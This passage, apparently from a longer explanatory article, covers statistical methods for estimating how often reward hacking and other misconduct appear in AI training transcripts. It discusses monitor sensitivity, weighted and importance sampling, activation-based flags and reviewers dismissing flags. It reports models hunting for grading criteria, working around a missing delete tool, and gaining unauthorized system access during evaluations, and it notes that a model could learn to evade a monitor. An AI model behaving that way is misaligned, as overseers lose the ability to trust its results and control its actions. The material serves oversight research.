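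Their planning shows why assuming a monitor's sensitivity is risky. They calculated that at a sensitivity of 50%, about 120 clean monitor readings would be enough to rule out flaws in 5% of transcripts, which matches 3/(0.5 × 0.05). At a sensitivity of 17%, they would need about 350.

The people grading the final test set could see the monitors' output, which may have influenced their judgments. Readers who know that a transcript was not flagged will probably expect to find nothing in it. A safer approach is to mix flagged and unflagged transcripts and hide the flags until the readers have recorded their decisions.

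### Sampling by score

Many monitors give a score instead of a flag, and reviewers can use the scores to give concerning transcripts a higher chance of being read without excluding any others. The image-sharing company Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and how a language model then labels the selected items.

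The sample overrepresents risky items, so the estimate divides each item's contribution by its selection probability. If two items have the same number of views and one is 50 times as likely to be selected, the likelier one counts for one-fiftieth as much as the other. This works only if every item has some chance of selection, so Pinterest adds a small constant to the risk term to keep the probability above zero.

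Choosing the probabilities purely for efficiency can undermine this protection. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) derives a rule for deciding which texts people should read after a model has estimated the probability, f, that each belongs in a category. For texts that matter equally, the chance of selection should be proportional to √(f(1 − f)). A text with f = 0.5 is then about 50 times as likely to be selected as one with f = 0.0001. According to the paper, the rule underestimates the error on texts where the model is confidently wrong. In a transcript review, those would include hacks that the monitor rates as harmless.

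When a weighted sample contains no cases, the estimated rate is zero and so is its usual margin of error. A valid upper bound has to allow for the possibility that the behavior occurs only in the transcripts least likely to be selected. Let c be the lowest selection probability of any transcript, divided by its probability in a simple random draw. Each draw then finds a case with probability at least c × p, so the 95% bound after n clean draws is about

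3/(c × n)

Here c plays the same role as the sensitivity s did for an imperfect reader. If a reviewer takes half of 3,000 draws from the whole run and half from the flagged 1%, c is 0.5 and the bound is 0.2%, twice the bound for a simple random sample of the same size. If the monitor does flag 90% of cases, the average case is about 45 times as likely to be selected as in a simple random sample, and the bound falls to about 0.0022%. The reviewer can report both figures and state that the second relies on the monitor.

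Dobi and colleagues also report an effective sample size, which reflects the precision lost to unequal weights. Using it in the rule of three can give a bound that is too low. Suppose 1 in 1,000 transcripts has a tenth of the usual chance of selection. A sample of 3,000 will probably contain none of these, so its effective size will be almost 3,000 and the rule will give a bound of 0.10%. The correct bound is 0.19%, because the behavior could occur in all of those rarely selected transcripts.

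### Making rare behavior more common

For a finished model, researchers can also generate new outputs in a way that makes failures more common. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, importance sampling, in which researchers sample from a distribution where the behavior is common, such as the outputs of an altered model. They then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

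Suppose the altered model fails in 1 of every 10 attempts, and each failure is 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model. In 1,000 attempts, the altered model will fail about 100 times, and each failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested importance sampling on a benchmark of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. But 10,000 ordinary samples with no failures give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, so the comparison can't confirm the method's accuracy for failures much rarer than that.

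The method can also miss whole kinds of failure, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls "under-coverage". If half of the original model's failures are a kind that the altered model almost never produces, most estimates will be about half the true rate. Occasionally one of those failures will appear with a very large weight and make the estimate far too high.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate text only from the original model, without a second one. They use signals from the model's internal activity to identify partly written outputs that look likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shift effort toward them.

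Importance sampling of this kind typically estimates how often one version of a model fails on a chosen prompt. It can't replace a sample from a training run, which contains many versions and prompts. It is more useful after a reviewer has found a suspicious task and wants to know how often the final model would exploit it.

### Flags from a model's internal activity

A monitor can also screen for signs that never appear in the text. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers selected features related to reward hacking, deception, unsafe behavior and similar concerns. They periodically sampled training transcripts, recorded each feature's highest activation in each one, and flagged transcripts in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration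 set.

A Claude-based system then grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for notable or concerning behavior and read the worst clusters themselves.

In one of the transcripts they found, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the filesystem for grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this workaround.

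These cases can't be turned into a rate. If the transcripts resemble the calibration set, the 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of them for each feature, however much misconduct they contain. With 100 independent features, about 63% of transcripts would get at least one flag. The researchers also read the worst clusters rather than a random selection, and Anthropic does not say how many transcripts the pipeline processed or how many problems the unflagged transcripts contained.

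Random samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts could be used to estimate how often a behavior occurs if people can recognize it in the text. Readers would miss reasoning that leaves no trace in the text, and detecting such reasoning is the best reason to look at a model's internal activity.

### When people dismiss the flags

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes problems in both stages of the company's screening. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It allowed the flagged environments back only after they were fixed.

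Some flawed environments went undetected. Monitors correctly flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. Such a mistake can affect thousands of episodes because the environment stays in training. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier for these environments by adapting one that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It designed the training version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If a model learned to evade a monitor, any earlier measurement of the monitor's sensitivity would be too high. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained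 paused, waiting for human review or an updated classifier.

When readers wrongly dismiss flagged documents, the whole review becomes less sensitive. An elusion test that samples only the documents a search left out would not detect this loss. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already coded.

In the example run, 49,550 of the 50,000 flagged transcripts are harmless, so reviewers will get used to dismissing flags. A second person can check for mistakes by rereading a random sample of the dismissed transcripts. If reviewers dismiss 49,550 transcripts and the second reader finds no mistakes in a sample of 300, up to about 490 of the dismissals could still be wrong.
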